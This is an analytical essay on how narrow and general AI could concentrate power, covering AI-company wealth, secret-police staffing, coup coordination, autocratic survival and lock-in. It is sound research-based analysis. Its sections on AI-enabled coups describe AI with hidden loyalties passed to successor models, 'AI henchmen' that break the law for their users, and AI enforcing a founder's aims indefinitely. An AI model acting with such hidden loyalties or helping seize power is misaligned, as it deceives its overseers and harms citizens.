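Money can buy influence through lobbying, donations, patronage and the media. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) lists these among the ways AI companies might gain power. Medallion's profits have already helped both sides of US politics. Simons and his wife gave more than $109 million to Democratic candidates and committees from 2015, according to Oster and Burton, while Mercer and his daughter became major supporters of Donald Trump. Simons had about $31.8 billion, so he and his wife could have given far more, but each extra advertisement probably persuades fewer people than the last.

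A fortune can buy more political power in a small country. Bidzina Ivanishvili, a billionaire who made his fortune in Russia, founded a party in Georgia and won the 2012 election, when the country's annual output was about $16 billion. He became prime minister and remained the country's most powerful politician long after leaving that office. The Medallion hedge fund could make more than $6 billion before fees in a good year, enough to pay 1,000 officers, judges and legislators $6 million each.

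Selectorate theory suggests that such an attempt might still fail because the ruler can take the money away, and the supporters have to believe that the payments will continue. Shares and bank deposits are entries in registers, and their owner depends on courts, exchanges and banks to respect them. In 2003, Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, who had financed opposition parties. The government charged his oil company, Yukos, billions of dollars in back taxes and sold off its main assets, most of which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them.

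These cases show that a state can usually defeat a rich opponent, but the same power makes the ruler harder to challenge. Democracies can use gentler remedies, with antitrust law to stop collusion or break up a monopoly and taxes to slow the growth of a fortune. In 2021, current and former Renaissance executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle a dispute over taxes on Medallion's profits, some of which dated from more than a decade earlier. Both remedies are slow and depend on officials whom the company has not bought. Neither protects citizens from a government that itself runs the trading system or the payment network.

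### Why general AI could concentrate more of the economy

A trading system makes money from price changes and eventually runs out of profitable trades. A rent-setting program makes money from rents and eventually runs out of tenants who can pay. Carvalho argues that general AI could escape these limits because almost every industry would need it. A company that controlled the best general AI could sell the equivalent of accountants, engineers and salespeople across industries without building a separate system for each.

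He describes two ways such a company could absorb much of the economy, a process he calls an "AI black hole". It could buy its suppliers and customers, helped by cheap capital and light regulation if the government supported it for national security reasons. It could also raise its prices once customers had no alternative. Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. After the staff have left, the supplier can take almost all of the savings by raising its price to nearly $10 million, because hiring and training replacements would cost the firm at least that much.

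Carvalho thinks a supplier of general AI could cut off a disfavoured company, or impose the equivalent of a national strike on another country. A payment network has a similar power, but it can only stop people from paying for work, whereas the AI supplier could withdraw the work itself.

Carvalho calls this worst case a tail risk. It requires the leading companies to keep a large lead, which he considered less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025. If anyone could run general AI on their own computer, the supplier's threat to cut off access would have little force. The profits might then go to whoever built the most popular services on top of the models, as happened with Google and Amazon on the internet. Carvalho expects that outcome to concentrate less power, though still a considerable amount.

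He also warns that governments could protect the leading companies by restricting who may develop advanced AI. Bans with exceptions carry this risk. Aguirre's rules would in practice prohibit AGI until a developer proved that people could control it. The first company to obtain a licence might then have no legal competitors, at least for a time, in a market that covers most kinds of work.

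## How many people a regime would still need

A ruler who used every narrow system described so far would still depend on police officers, technicians and prison guards. How much they could restrain him depends partly on their number and how likely they are to refuse an order. Secret police are a good place to start because estimates of their staff exist from both before and after modern surveillance.

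### The Stasi and China's secret police

By 1988, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the archive that holds its records. The country had about 16.5 million people, or one full-time Stasi employee for every 180. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the informers' main motive was political ideology.

China has far fewer secret police for its size than East Germany had. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, Pei (2024) used local yearbooks and police textbooks to estimate how many officers work in the police ministry's political security units. He said in an interview with China Leadership Monitor (2024) that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match East Germany's ratio. China's entire uniformed police force has about 2 million officers.

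| | East Germany, 1988–89 | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Secret police | 91,015 | 60,000–100,000 |
| People per secret police officer | 165–180 | 14,000–23,000 |
| Informers | 189,000 | 9.8–15.4 million |
| Informers as a share of the population | About 1.1% | 0.7–1.1% |

China's secret police were already few before they had cameras or software, so the technology does not explain why the force is small. In Puyang, a city in Henan province, the political security unit had 40 officers in 1993, or 2.4% of the local police. Pei thinks the national share today is around 3%. China keeps the force small by leaving routine surveillance to ordinary police stations, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. Relative to its population, it also recruits about as many informers as East Germany did.

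Machines could do some of the informers' work. Pei told WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) that about 40% of the informers recruited by the police watch a particular place, such as a station or shopping mall. Another 50% collect general information, and 10% infiltrate criminal or dissident groups. Cameras could replace many of those who watch stations, and software that reads messages could pick up complaints about unemployment. Neither could monitor a meeting in someone's kitchen if the guests had left their phones at home. A language model could join a dissident group online under a false name, but the single-task ban would forbid this.

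Watching one person closely still takes a lot of labour. Around politically sensitive dates, Chinese authorities sometimes assign five people to a single target. Pei estimates that the two main watch lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, so watching even 1% of them this way would take 365,000 to 635,000 people. He thinks an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1% of the population into protest.

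Beraja and colleagues found more direct evidence that AI replaces police. A year after buying AI, Chinese police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that facial recognition replaces officers on the street but requires others to analyse its results. The finding covers only new hires, and language models could take over some of the desk work too. Even so, the shift to desk work matters to a ruler because an analyst may see the whole list of people under surveillance and could leak it, while a patrol officer knows what happens on a few streets.

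### Adding up the remaining staff

Suppose a country of 50 million people uses only systems that even the single-task ban would allow. The table combines the earlier examples of reading messages and guarding 500 buildings with the following rough assumptions. Without these systems, the country would employ as many online commentators per person as China does. Checking a suspect takes an officer one day, and the police check 1% of the population each year, whether software or informers supply the names. The government holds 50,000 political prisoners and needs one guard for every five.

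| Task | Staff without AI | Staff with narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private messages | 406,000 | 3,400 |
| Writing propaganda posts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Guarding buildings | 8,400 | 1,100 |
| Checking suspects | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Guarding prisoners | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 436,600 | 16,800 |

The 96% fall in the total exaggerates how many fewer people the ruler needs, because no government would have hired 406,000 people to read messages. It would have left most messages unread. Without the row for message readers, the total falls from 30,600 to 13,400, and most of those who remain are prison guards. In this example, narrow AI mainly adds surveillance that the government could not have afforded before.

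An article in Lawfare argues that a largely automated police force would need far fewer people, so a commander would have fewer officers to win over. That is true of guarding buildings but much less true of running prisons. The table also omits the army, the courts and the people who maintain equipment such as facial-recognition cameras, which need constant cleaning.

### When one refusal is enough

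A simple model shows when a smaller staff helps a plotter. Suppose a plan needs n key supporters and each refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, each person's chance of refusing, is 1%, the chance that nobody refuses is 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500. Cutting the number from 5,000 to 500 would hardly help the regime, because someone would still almost certainly refuse, but cutting it from 500 to 10 would make an open refusal unlikely. The chance of a refusal is about even when the number of people is 0.69/p, which is 69 in this example.

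Most of the 16,800 people in the table would not count towards n. A guard who locks up one more prisoner may not know that a coup is under way. The model applies to people who would recognise the plan and could stop it by refusing, such as the officer who has to release the ammunition or the engineer who has to change the access codes.

It also assumes that a single refusal stops the plan. That is realistic for a secret plot, which one person can expose, but many plans can go ahead despite a few refusals. If a plan with 100 supporters can tolerate two refusals, its chance of going ahead rises from 37% to 92%. With 500 supporters, the chance rises only to 12%.

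A refusal to obey achieves less if the ruler can replace the person who refuses. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. His superiors replaced him, and the 38th took part in the massacre of protesters that June. Xu went to prison. According to Pei, the crackdown split the party and badly damaged its reputation, and the government afterwards put much more effort into preventing protests. The leadership had learned how much depending on the army could harm the party.

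### Why soldiers refuse together

Soldiers do not decide independently whether to support a coup, because each has to guess what the others will do. Singh's *Seizing power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to choose the same side as the others. He rejects two common views, that a coup is a battle won by the more competent side and that it is a violent election in which officers choose the side they prefer.

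One officer's choice will rarely decide who wins, but he may go to prison if he picks the losing side. If losing is equally bad for him on either side, he should join the plotters when he thinks their chance of success is above 50%. A broadcast that raises every officer's estimate from 40% to 60% could therefore win over the whole army without changing anyone's politics.

The refusal model can include this effect. Suppose that nine times in ten, the officers expect the plan to succeed, and each has a 0.1% chance of refusing. One time in ten, they expect it to fail, and each has a 9.1% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 1%, but the results are very different.

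| Key supporters | Chance of no refusal, independent decisions | Chance of no refusal, shared expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 81% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 55% |

A plotter with 500 supporters now has a better than even chance of meeting no refusals. But when the officers expect the plot to fail, about 45 of them refuse at once. The number of supporters therefore matters less than the simple model implies, and their beliefs about one another matter more.

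In August 1991, the plotters of the Moscow coup had much more military force than Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters had little support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled an attack on the parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. In the Philippines in February 1986, a helicopter unit sent to attack rebel officers in Manila landed in their camp and joined them instead. President Ferdinand Marcos fled the next day.

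Orbach accepts the coordination theory but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, plotters assured other officers that the army was behind them, but few would follow them once they knew Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, a military revolt lost its remaining support when the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. These cases can fit the theory if loyalty to a leader, or the sight of a crowd, changes whom officers expect their colleagues to follow.

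Narrow AI could change those expectations too. A ruler with a few hundred autonomous weapons might not be able to defeat his army, but officers who knew he could count on the weapons would be more likely to expect him to win. He could also use feed-ranking software to hide news of desertions, or a voice-cloning program to fake a general's pledge of support. The deception would only have to last a few hours. But a rumour that the weapons' technicians had walked out could reverse the officers' expectations just as fast.

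### AI-enabled coups with narrow systems only

With the expert-level AI that Davidson and colleagues consider, a plotter would have to persuade almost nobody. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of it. They name three risk factors: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. They say all three require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper appeared.

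Loyalty to one leader is the easiest to reproduce with narrow systems. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. A narrow weapon needs no such training because it obeys whoever controls it. If the head of state holds the only codes, he has a force that is loyal to him alone. He could not replace a whole civil service with narrow systems, but he could replace parts of it. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and software that issues fines or selects firms for inspection would let him use those powers against opponents.

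An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. The main worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that an AI company's chief executive replaces the staff with obedient AI and has it pass a hidden loyalty on to each new model, until the army is using one of those models. Narrow software can also contain a hidden function, but it cannot decide for itself when to act, adapt its behaviour to a suspicious inspector, or design its successor. People would have to insert the function and keep it secret, and any of them might talk. A ban on general AI would therefore prevent the most dangerous form of hidden loyalty but leave the old problem of dishonest suppliers who hide functions in their software.

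Exclusive access to narrow AI would also give less of an advantage. Superhuman political strategy requires a broad understanding of people and institutions, so a narrow system could not provide it. Hacking is more specialised, so a program that only found flaws in software could help someone disable a fleet of drones, especially if they all ran the same code. But building a rival fleet in secret would be much harder. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company replaces all its employees with AI and orders its robots to build an army of tiny drones. With narrow systems, the company would still need engineers, suppliers and drivers, and any of them could alert the police. However, a ban on general AI would create one new danger, because anyone who secretly broke the ban and built it would have exclusive access to it.

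### Safeguards for simple machines

Davidson and colleagues propose many safeguards, some of which work only for AI that can understand what its user wants. AI companies would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. They would also record how people used the models, build security that even senior executives could not bypass, and share information about the models' abilities with legislators from all the major parties. Independent auditors would examine the models and their training data. Governments would protect whistleblowers and avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project.

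The paper's proposals for military AI suit narrow weapons better. It proposes that no single person should control enough of these weapons to stage a coup, that armies should buy them from several independent suppliers, and that each should have a remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network. It also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home. A manufacturer could partly enforce this with a lock that disables the weapon inside the country's borders, but the country then couldn't use the weapon there against an invader.

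A law requiring several people to approve an order raises the number of people a regime needs, even when the machines need few operators. If each approving officer has an independent 20% chance of refusing an order to attack the parliament, the chance that all of them approve is 80% with one officer, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The law works only if the ruler cannot appoint friends as the approving officers. An off-switch has a similar weakness, since plotters who captured it could disable the weapons defending the government.

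Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because some leaders may try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arises. They also point out that a government cannot change its suppliers' terms of service on its own. But a government can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

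### The decisions officials make

Whoever seizes power must also govern, and narrow systems are poor at that. When a river floods, a narrow system might predict the water level accurately, but people would still have to decide which villages to evacuate, find buses and persuade a reluctant mayor to leave. Ministries deal with unexpected combinations of problems all the time, so a ruler who dismissed his officials would soon have to replace them.

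Even a correct prediction may have no effect unless officials act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a field test in which a tax department used software to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the software had flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, claimed repeatedly in 2025 that AI would automate the US federal government. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) objected that AI can make officials' work more stressful, give each of them more responsibility and lead to worse decisions. If so, automation might make a government less competent without making it much less dependent on its staff.

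But officials also restrain rulers through everyday discretion, and narrow systems can take over some of that. Suppose a ruler wants the tax office to harass newspapers that criticise him. An inspector who dislikes the policy can put their files at the bottom of the pile. If software chooses which firms to inspect, someone can add a variable that makes it pick the newspapers more often, and most inspectors will never know. Bullock and colleagues list the automation of officials' discretion among the ways general AI could upset the balance between state power and liberty. Narrow software can already automate routine decisions, which a ruler can use to do a great deal of harm.

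China's informers show how common quiet refusal can be. According to Pei's interview with WBUR, those recruited by local governments deliver an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, so at least 60% deliver none. Pei attributes this to people being afraid to say no when they are recruited. A taxi driver who refuses to sign up may lose his licence, so he agrees and then does nothing. Some informers may also have nothing to report, but a camera above the taxi rank would record the passengers whether or not the driver cooperated.

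### Could a general model refuse an unlawful order?

Narrow software that ranks firms cannot detect that the list contains only the president's critics, but a general model could, and its developers might be able to train it to object. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users only within the law. They define an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert, and their main concern is agents that exercise government power.

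O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever doing so benefits their user and the risk is low enough. A henchman may still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police. People usually obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they respect it, but a henchman would lack that respect. They warn that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

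*Law-Following AI* argues that language models can read a statute, look up relevant cases and reason about both, so there is no longer a need to translate laws into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined doing for a few. The proposal gives priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law rather than requiring perfect obedience to every law, and an agent could sometimes act when it was unsure whether something was legal. Legal immunities often protect officials and governments from being held responsible afterwards, so the paper calls for checks before an agent starts work. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise call for verifying that agents will obey the law even when someone tells them to break it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) published the results of a workshop on the idea in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following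 AI*.

This strengthens the earlier objection that a single-task ban would leave only machines that cannot refuse orders. The other bans would let an army use a general model to check orders before they reach its drones. An army could instead leave that job to human lawyers, who are slower but already available.

The argument is weaker if the ruler writes the laws. After an executive coup, a president may be able to do everything legally, and an AI official that followed the law would help him enforce his decrees. Someone also has to decide what the law means when the president and the courts disagree. Davidson and colleagues find problems with each obvious answer. If AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person has too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it interprets the rules by itself, it may accept a loophole that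 nobody foresaw. They recommend testing models on an enormous range of difficult cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on the models.

Law-following AI would protect citizens only where courts, legislators or independent companies could stop a ruler from acquiring AI that obeys illegal orders instead. Where they could, law-following systems might refuse such orders more reliably than frightened soldiers would, because the systems' refusal would not depend on which side seemed likely to win.

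### Workers and taxpayers

A ruler with loyal machines may still need citizens to pay for them. Countries rich in oil often have less accountable governments, because the state can fund itself with oil money instead of taxes from its people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI could have the same effect. If a government could raise enormous revenue by taxing AI companies, its leader would have less economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, and citizens would find it harder to resist a seizure of power. The writer Luke Drago called this problem "the intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay.

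The argument depends on how much work AI can do. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year and the government collects 30% of it, or $300 billion. If narrow systems do 10% of the work and the government taxes their owners at the same rate, $270 billion still comes from people's work. A general strike would cost the ruler at least 90% of his revenue. If general AI and robots did 95% of the work, the same strike might cost him only 5%.

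Partial automation can make a strike more damaging. If building a car takes ten steps and machines do nine of them, the workers at the remaining step can still stop the factory. They also produce more per person than before, so the ruler loses more tax revenue for each worker who strikes. General AI would remove this leverage because it could take over the last step too.

Oil states are the main exception. A ruler who lives on oil money hardly needs taxpayers, so narrow AI surveillance and weapons might remove much of his remaining dependence on the population. He would still need people to produce the oil. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran stopped the country's exports, and the Shah left about three weeks later. With narrow AI running the wells and pipelines, a ruler might need only a few thousand such workers, and he could hire foreigners and deport any who went on strike.

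## How long such rule could last

Entrenchment might keep a dictatorship in place for sixty years instead of thirty, but younger citizens may outlive and undo it. Lock-in is a different danger, because it is entrenchment that lasts indefinitely, beyond the lives of those who set it up. Narrow AI could plausibly prolong a ruler's time in office, but to produce lock-in it would have to keep serving his purposes after he and everyone he trusted had died.

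### How long autocracies survive

A dictatorship often survives the fall of its dictator. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group supplies leaders and who influences policy. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, as in Iran in 1979. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

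A new dictatorship can also inherit the surveillance tools of the government it replaces. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of biometric databases that the previous government and its foreign backers had built. The same surveillance may therefore continue long after the government that installed it has gone.

Military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports a rate of about 3.7% across all autocracies between 2001 and 2017, excluding regimes that foreign invaders toppled. If a regime has the same chance r of falling every year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − r)ᵗ.

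| Chance of falling each year | Example | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Military regimes | 5 years | About 1 in a million |
| 3.7% | All autocracies, 2001–2017 | 18 years | 2% |
| 2% | Monarchies | 34 years | 13% |
| 0.07% | Hypothetical | 990 years | 93% |

At the monarchies' annual risk of falling, a regime has about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. This calculation assumes constant risk, so it underestimates the odds for regimes that grow safer with age. Still, to have a 50% chance of lasting that long, a regime would need an average annual risk about one-fiftieth of the recent rate.

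### Does digital repression help regimes survive?

Frantz and her co-authors tested this with an index built from experts' ratings of how much each government censors, monitors or shuts down social media, filters or shuts down the internet, and provides social media it controls. Regimes that scored one unit higher, a little more than a standard deviation, were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year. Taken at face value, that would cut the annual risk from 3.7% to 2.4% and give a regime an even chance of lasting 29 years instead of 18.

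The finding disappears under other standard statistical methods, and it rests on comparisons between regimes that may differ in many other ways. When Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within individual regimes, more digital repression had no detectable effect on the risk of collapse.

It did reduce protest. A one-unit increase lowered the chance of any protest in a year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. In Cambodia, after a disputed election in 2013, the government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafés in one province and created a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, though the government had also used brute force.

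More digital repression also went with more torture and political killing. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (2025) likewise links the covert use of digital tools to a history of overt repression. Regimes seem to use these tools to direct their interrogators rather than replace them. But the index includes crude measures such as internet shutdowns, and the data end before police had language models, so current systems could have a larger effect.

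### Revolts, coups, slumps and defeats

Coups stopped being the main threat to autocratic regimes before AI could have had much to do with it. Between 1946 and 2000, according to Frantz and colleagues, coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only 9% of those that fell, while protests and elections each ended 23%.

Svolik's figures, in which insiders caused two-thirds of falls, are compatible with this because he counted leaders rather than regimes. Colleagues who remove a dictator often want to keep the system that employs them. Surveillance of colleagues therefore protects the ruler more than surveillance of crowds does, but it protects the regime less. Some tools protect both. For example, China often leaves posts about local corruption online so that the leadership can monitor its own officials.

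Narrow systems offer less protection against economic decline. An influential earlier study concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships, but Geddes and colleagues point out that it counted only transitions to democracy and so missed every dictatorship that fell to another one. Cheap software may help a regime through a slump by letting it keep monitoring messages when it can no longer afford informers. But the regime must still pay the police and prison guards who act on the results, and the software cannot rescue failing banks. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* adds that the tools of control may themselves create discontent.

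In Svolik's data, foreign intervention seldom removed a leader. Drones and autonomous weapons could make this even rarer by letting a ruler defend the country without having to trust a competent army. They would give less protection against an invader with equally good weapons.

### Why succession is the hardest problem

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government could become permanent even though every ruler dies. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and asks whether that was inherent or a lucky accident. Killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. In both countries, the successors changed a system that their predecessors had defended with enormous violence.

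Caplan thinks foreign examples make succession riskier for a totalitarian state. The state has to learn from freer countries or fall behind them, so it exposes its future leaders to ideas that may destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no other countries to serve as examples.

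He argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation "just weren’t evil enough to retain power" (Econlib, 2010). In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who far outnumber the true believers after two generations. The historian Stephen Kotkin also argues, in ChinaTalk's *Kotkin on China*, that Gorbachev's reforms from above ultimately destroyed Soviet communism. Soviet economic troubles gave Gorbachev reasons to reform that were unrelated to squeamishness, but a harsher leader might have responded differently.

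Narrow AI does little to prevent this kind of ending. It could help a dying ruler watch his chosen heir's rivals. It could also rate candidates' loyalty, but with the same weaknesses as software that looks for coup plotters. Once the heir has the access codes, the heir controls the cameras and weapons. A reformer like Gorbachev could then order the engineers to turn off a surveillance network built by a ruler like Stalin.

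It might even make succession harder. A ruler who replaces his allies with machines moves towards what Geddes and colleagues call a personalist dictatorship, in which one person controls policy and appointments. These regimes fall at about the same rate as their leaders, because they seldom have a strong party or army leadership to carry on. After losing power, 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personalist leaders avoided these fates, compared with 80% of dominant-party leaders. A ruler who relied on machines instead of allies would therefore have good reason to stay in office for life, and his regime might well end with him.

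The best-known estimate of the chance of lock-in is Caplan's. He gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more (Econlib, 2008). He acknowledged that this was a guess, and he made it before the current generation of AI. He also worried that governments might unite against threats such as engineered pandemics and adopt totalitarian surveillance to prevent them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that concern but argues that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk. MIRI's draft treaty would fall well short of a world government, since its members would still govern themselves and could still serve as foreign examples for one another.

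### How general AI could produce lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that general AI could keep an institution pursuing the same aims for millions of years, perhaps much longer. The argument has five main steps:

1. **Store the aims.** The founders record what they want in digital form, with enough copies and error correction to prevent any loss.
2. **Interpret them.** An AI system that understands those aims in detail, or an emulation of a founder's brain, decides what they require in situations the founders never imagined.
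3. **Carry them out.** AI systems do the work of officials, soldiers and engineers, so the institution no longer depends on people who might change their minds.
4. **Prevent drift.** The systems check one another's decisions against the original record, and the institution restores any that have changed.
5. **Remove threats.** The institution becomes strong enough to defeat rebels and rivals and to survive natural disasters.

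The first step, preserving the ruler's instructions, needs no general AI. Suppose a ruler keeps copies in ten places, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and a technician replaces lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a million years, the chance is about one in 100 trillion. A war could destroy several copies at once, but the ruler could add more and spread them further apart.

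The second and third steps are where narrow systems fail. Suppose the founder left instructions to keep the nation "pure", and a century later a ministry has to decide whether citizens may use gene therapy. A text classifier cannot work out what the founder would have wanted. People would have to interpret the instructions, and they might read them as they pleased, as judges and priests have long done with old texts. People would also have to carry out the decision. General AI might keep enforcing the founder's wishes even when a successor tried to change course, but narrow systems would not.

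The fourth step addresses changes in general AI. It also assumes that developers can make such systems pursue the aims they are given, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. If developers failed, the AI might lock in aims that no ruler had chosen. Narrow systems can carry out part of the fifth step, because they can find and kill opponents, but they cannot respond to every new kind of threat.

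80,000 Hours argues that a regime could use AI systems to remain unchanged for millennia because the systems don't die. A narrow program can also run for a very long time, but it would not preserve the regime's purposes unless people kept using it to pursue them.

The single-task ban would leave a regime without any system that could interpret its founder's aims. Under MIRI's draft, a government could tune an existing model on a ruler's speeches and ask it what he would have done. Officials could still ignore the answer, but their ability to refuse provides less protection the more of their work the permitted models can do, so a late ban might leave the second and third steps partly possible.

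### Why narrow systems decay

A narrow system learns from past examples, and its accuracy falls when the world changes. In July 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that digitally added masks caused more errors in face-matching software developed before the pandemic. The best programs failed to match photographs of the same person about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% of the time with them. Many otherwise competent programs failed 20% to 50% of the time with masks. Developers soon produced versions that worked much better on masked faces, but people had to notice the problem, gather new data and retrain the software.

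Opponents can cause such changes deliberately. Suppose a censorship program catches 90% of forbidden posts, and each month users replace 5% of the coded phrases it can still recognise. After a year without retraining, it would recognise only 0.95¹², or 54%, of the phrases in use and catch about 49% of the posts. Retraining requires someone who understands the new phrases. Someone also has to keep adjusting the threshold because of the calibration dilemma described earlier.

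Hardware wears out as well. If each of the 290,000 cameras linked to Pudong's operations centre lasted six years, workers would have to replace about 130 a day. The replacements need lenses, chips and software that work with the old network, and a country under sanctions might struggle to buy them. A regime that lasted a century would also have to train several generations of engineers to maintain systems they did not design.

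Simple systems last longer. China's identity checks at hotels and railway stations need only accurate records and working scanners, and people can't evade them by inventing slang. A regime can also pay for improvements through police contracts, as in the cycle of autocracy and innovation that Beraja and colleagues describe. Language models permitted under Aguirre's rules or MIRI's draft could write and repair much of the software. Decaying narrow systems will therefore not necessarily stop working soon, but a regime must keep recruiting capable people to maintain them, and those people could sabotage, neglect or redirect them.

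### Could one country dominate the others?

A regime that dominated every other country might avoid both foreign defeat and the influence of foreign examples. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give one state a decisive military advantage. It would have to improve military power so suddenly that rivals could not keep up, and it would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Like advocates of a race to build superintelligence, the paper assumes that it would meet both conditions, but does so to show that such a race would be dangerous.

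Narrow systems are unlikely to meet the first condition for long. In Ukraine, for example, both armies use much the same cheap drones. Katzke and Futerman accept that several narrow superhuman systems together might bring economic benefits similar to those of general AI. That could make a country rich and powerful, but if the benefits spread gradually, its rivals could probably adopt many of the same systems.

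The second condition is hard to meet because an attacker has to destroy almost everything. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and image-recognition software helps an attacker find and destroy each one with 95% probability. On average, five survive, and the chance that none does is only 0.6%. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of 99.3% per launcher. Even then, it would run a 50% risk of losing at least one city.

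In these figures, each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. If all the launchers gave off the same radio signal, discovering that signal could expose them all. A narrow system might discover it, and none of the three bans would forbid that. The defender could respond with decoys, radio silence or missiles on submarines, and the attacker could not safely test whether its software still worked. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might strike first if it expected to lose its deterrent, so even a false belief in such a breakthrough could start a war.

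Nuclear deterrence does not protect every country. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a lead in narrow AI weapons could help a country defeat a neighbour that has neither nuclear weapons nor a strong ally. In 2020, Turkish and Israeli drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces and take back territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Ruling a hostile population permanently would be much harder, for the same reasons that holding a city is harder than bombing it. Nuclear weapons can also help a dictator stay in power, since foreign armies hesitate to remove one who has them.

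### Selling surveillance to other governments

A country can spread its methods of rule without conquering anyone. PRIO says China exports its surveillance tools through direct sales, technology partnerships and the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. Frantz and colleagues cite a 2019 count that found technology from the Chinese company Huawei in more than a dozen authoritarian countries. They also cite reports that private Israeli companies sold spying software to governments including Angola, Bahrain and Nicaragua. A buyer can train a small group of officials to use these tools, often with the seller's help, instead of building a force like the Stasi.

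*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. AI imports from the United States showed no such pattern. The purchases from China coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. But a government planning a crackdown has reason to buy facial recognition, so the technology may not have caused the decline.

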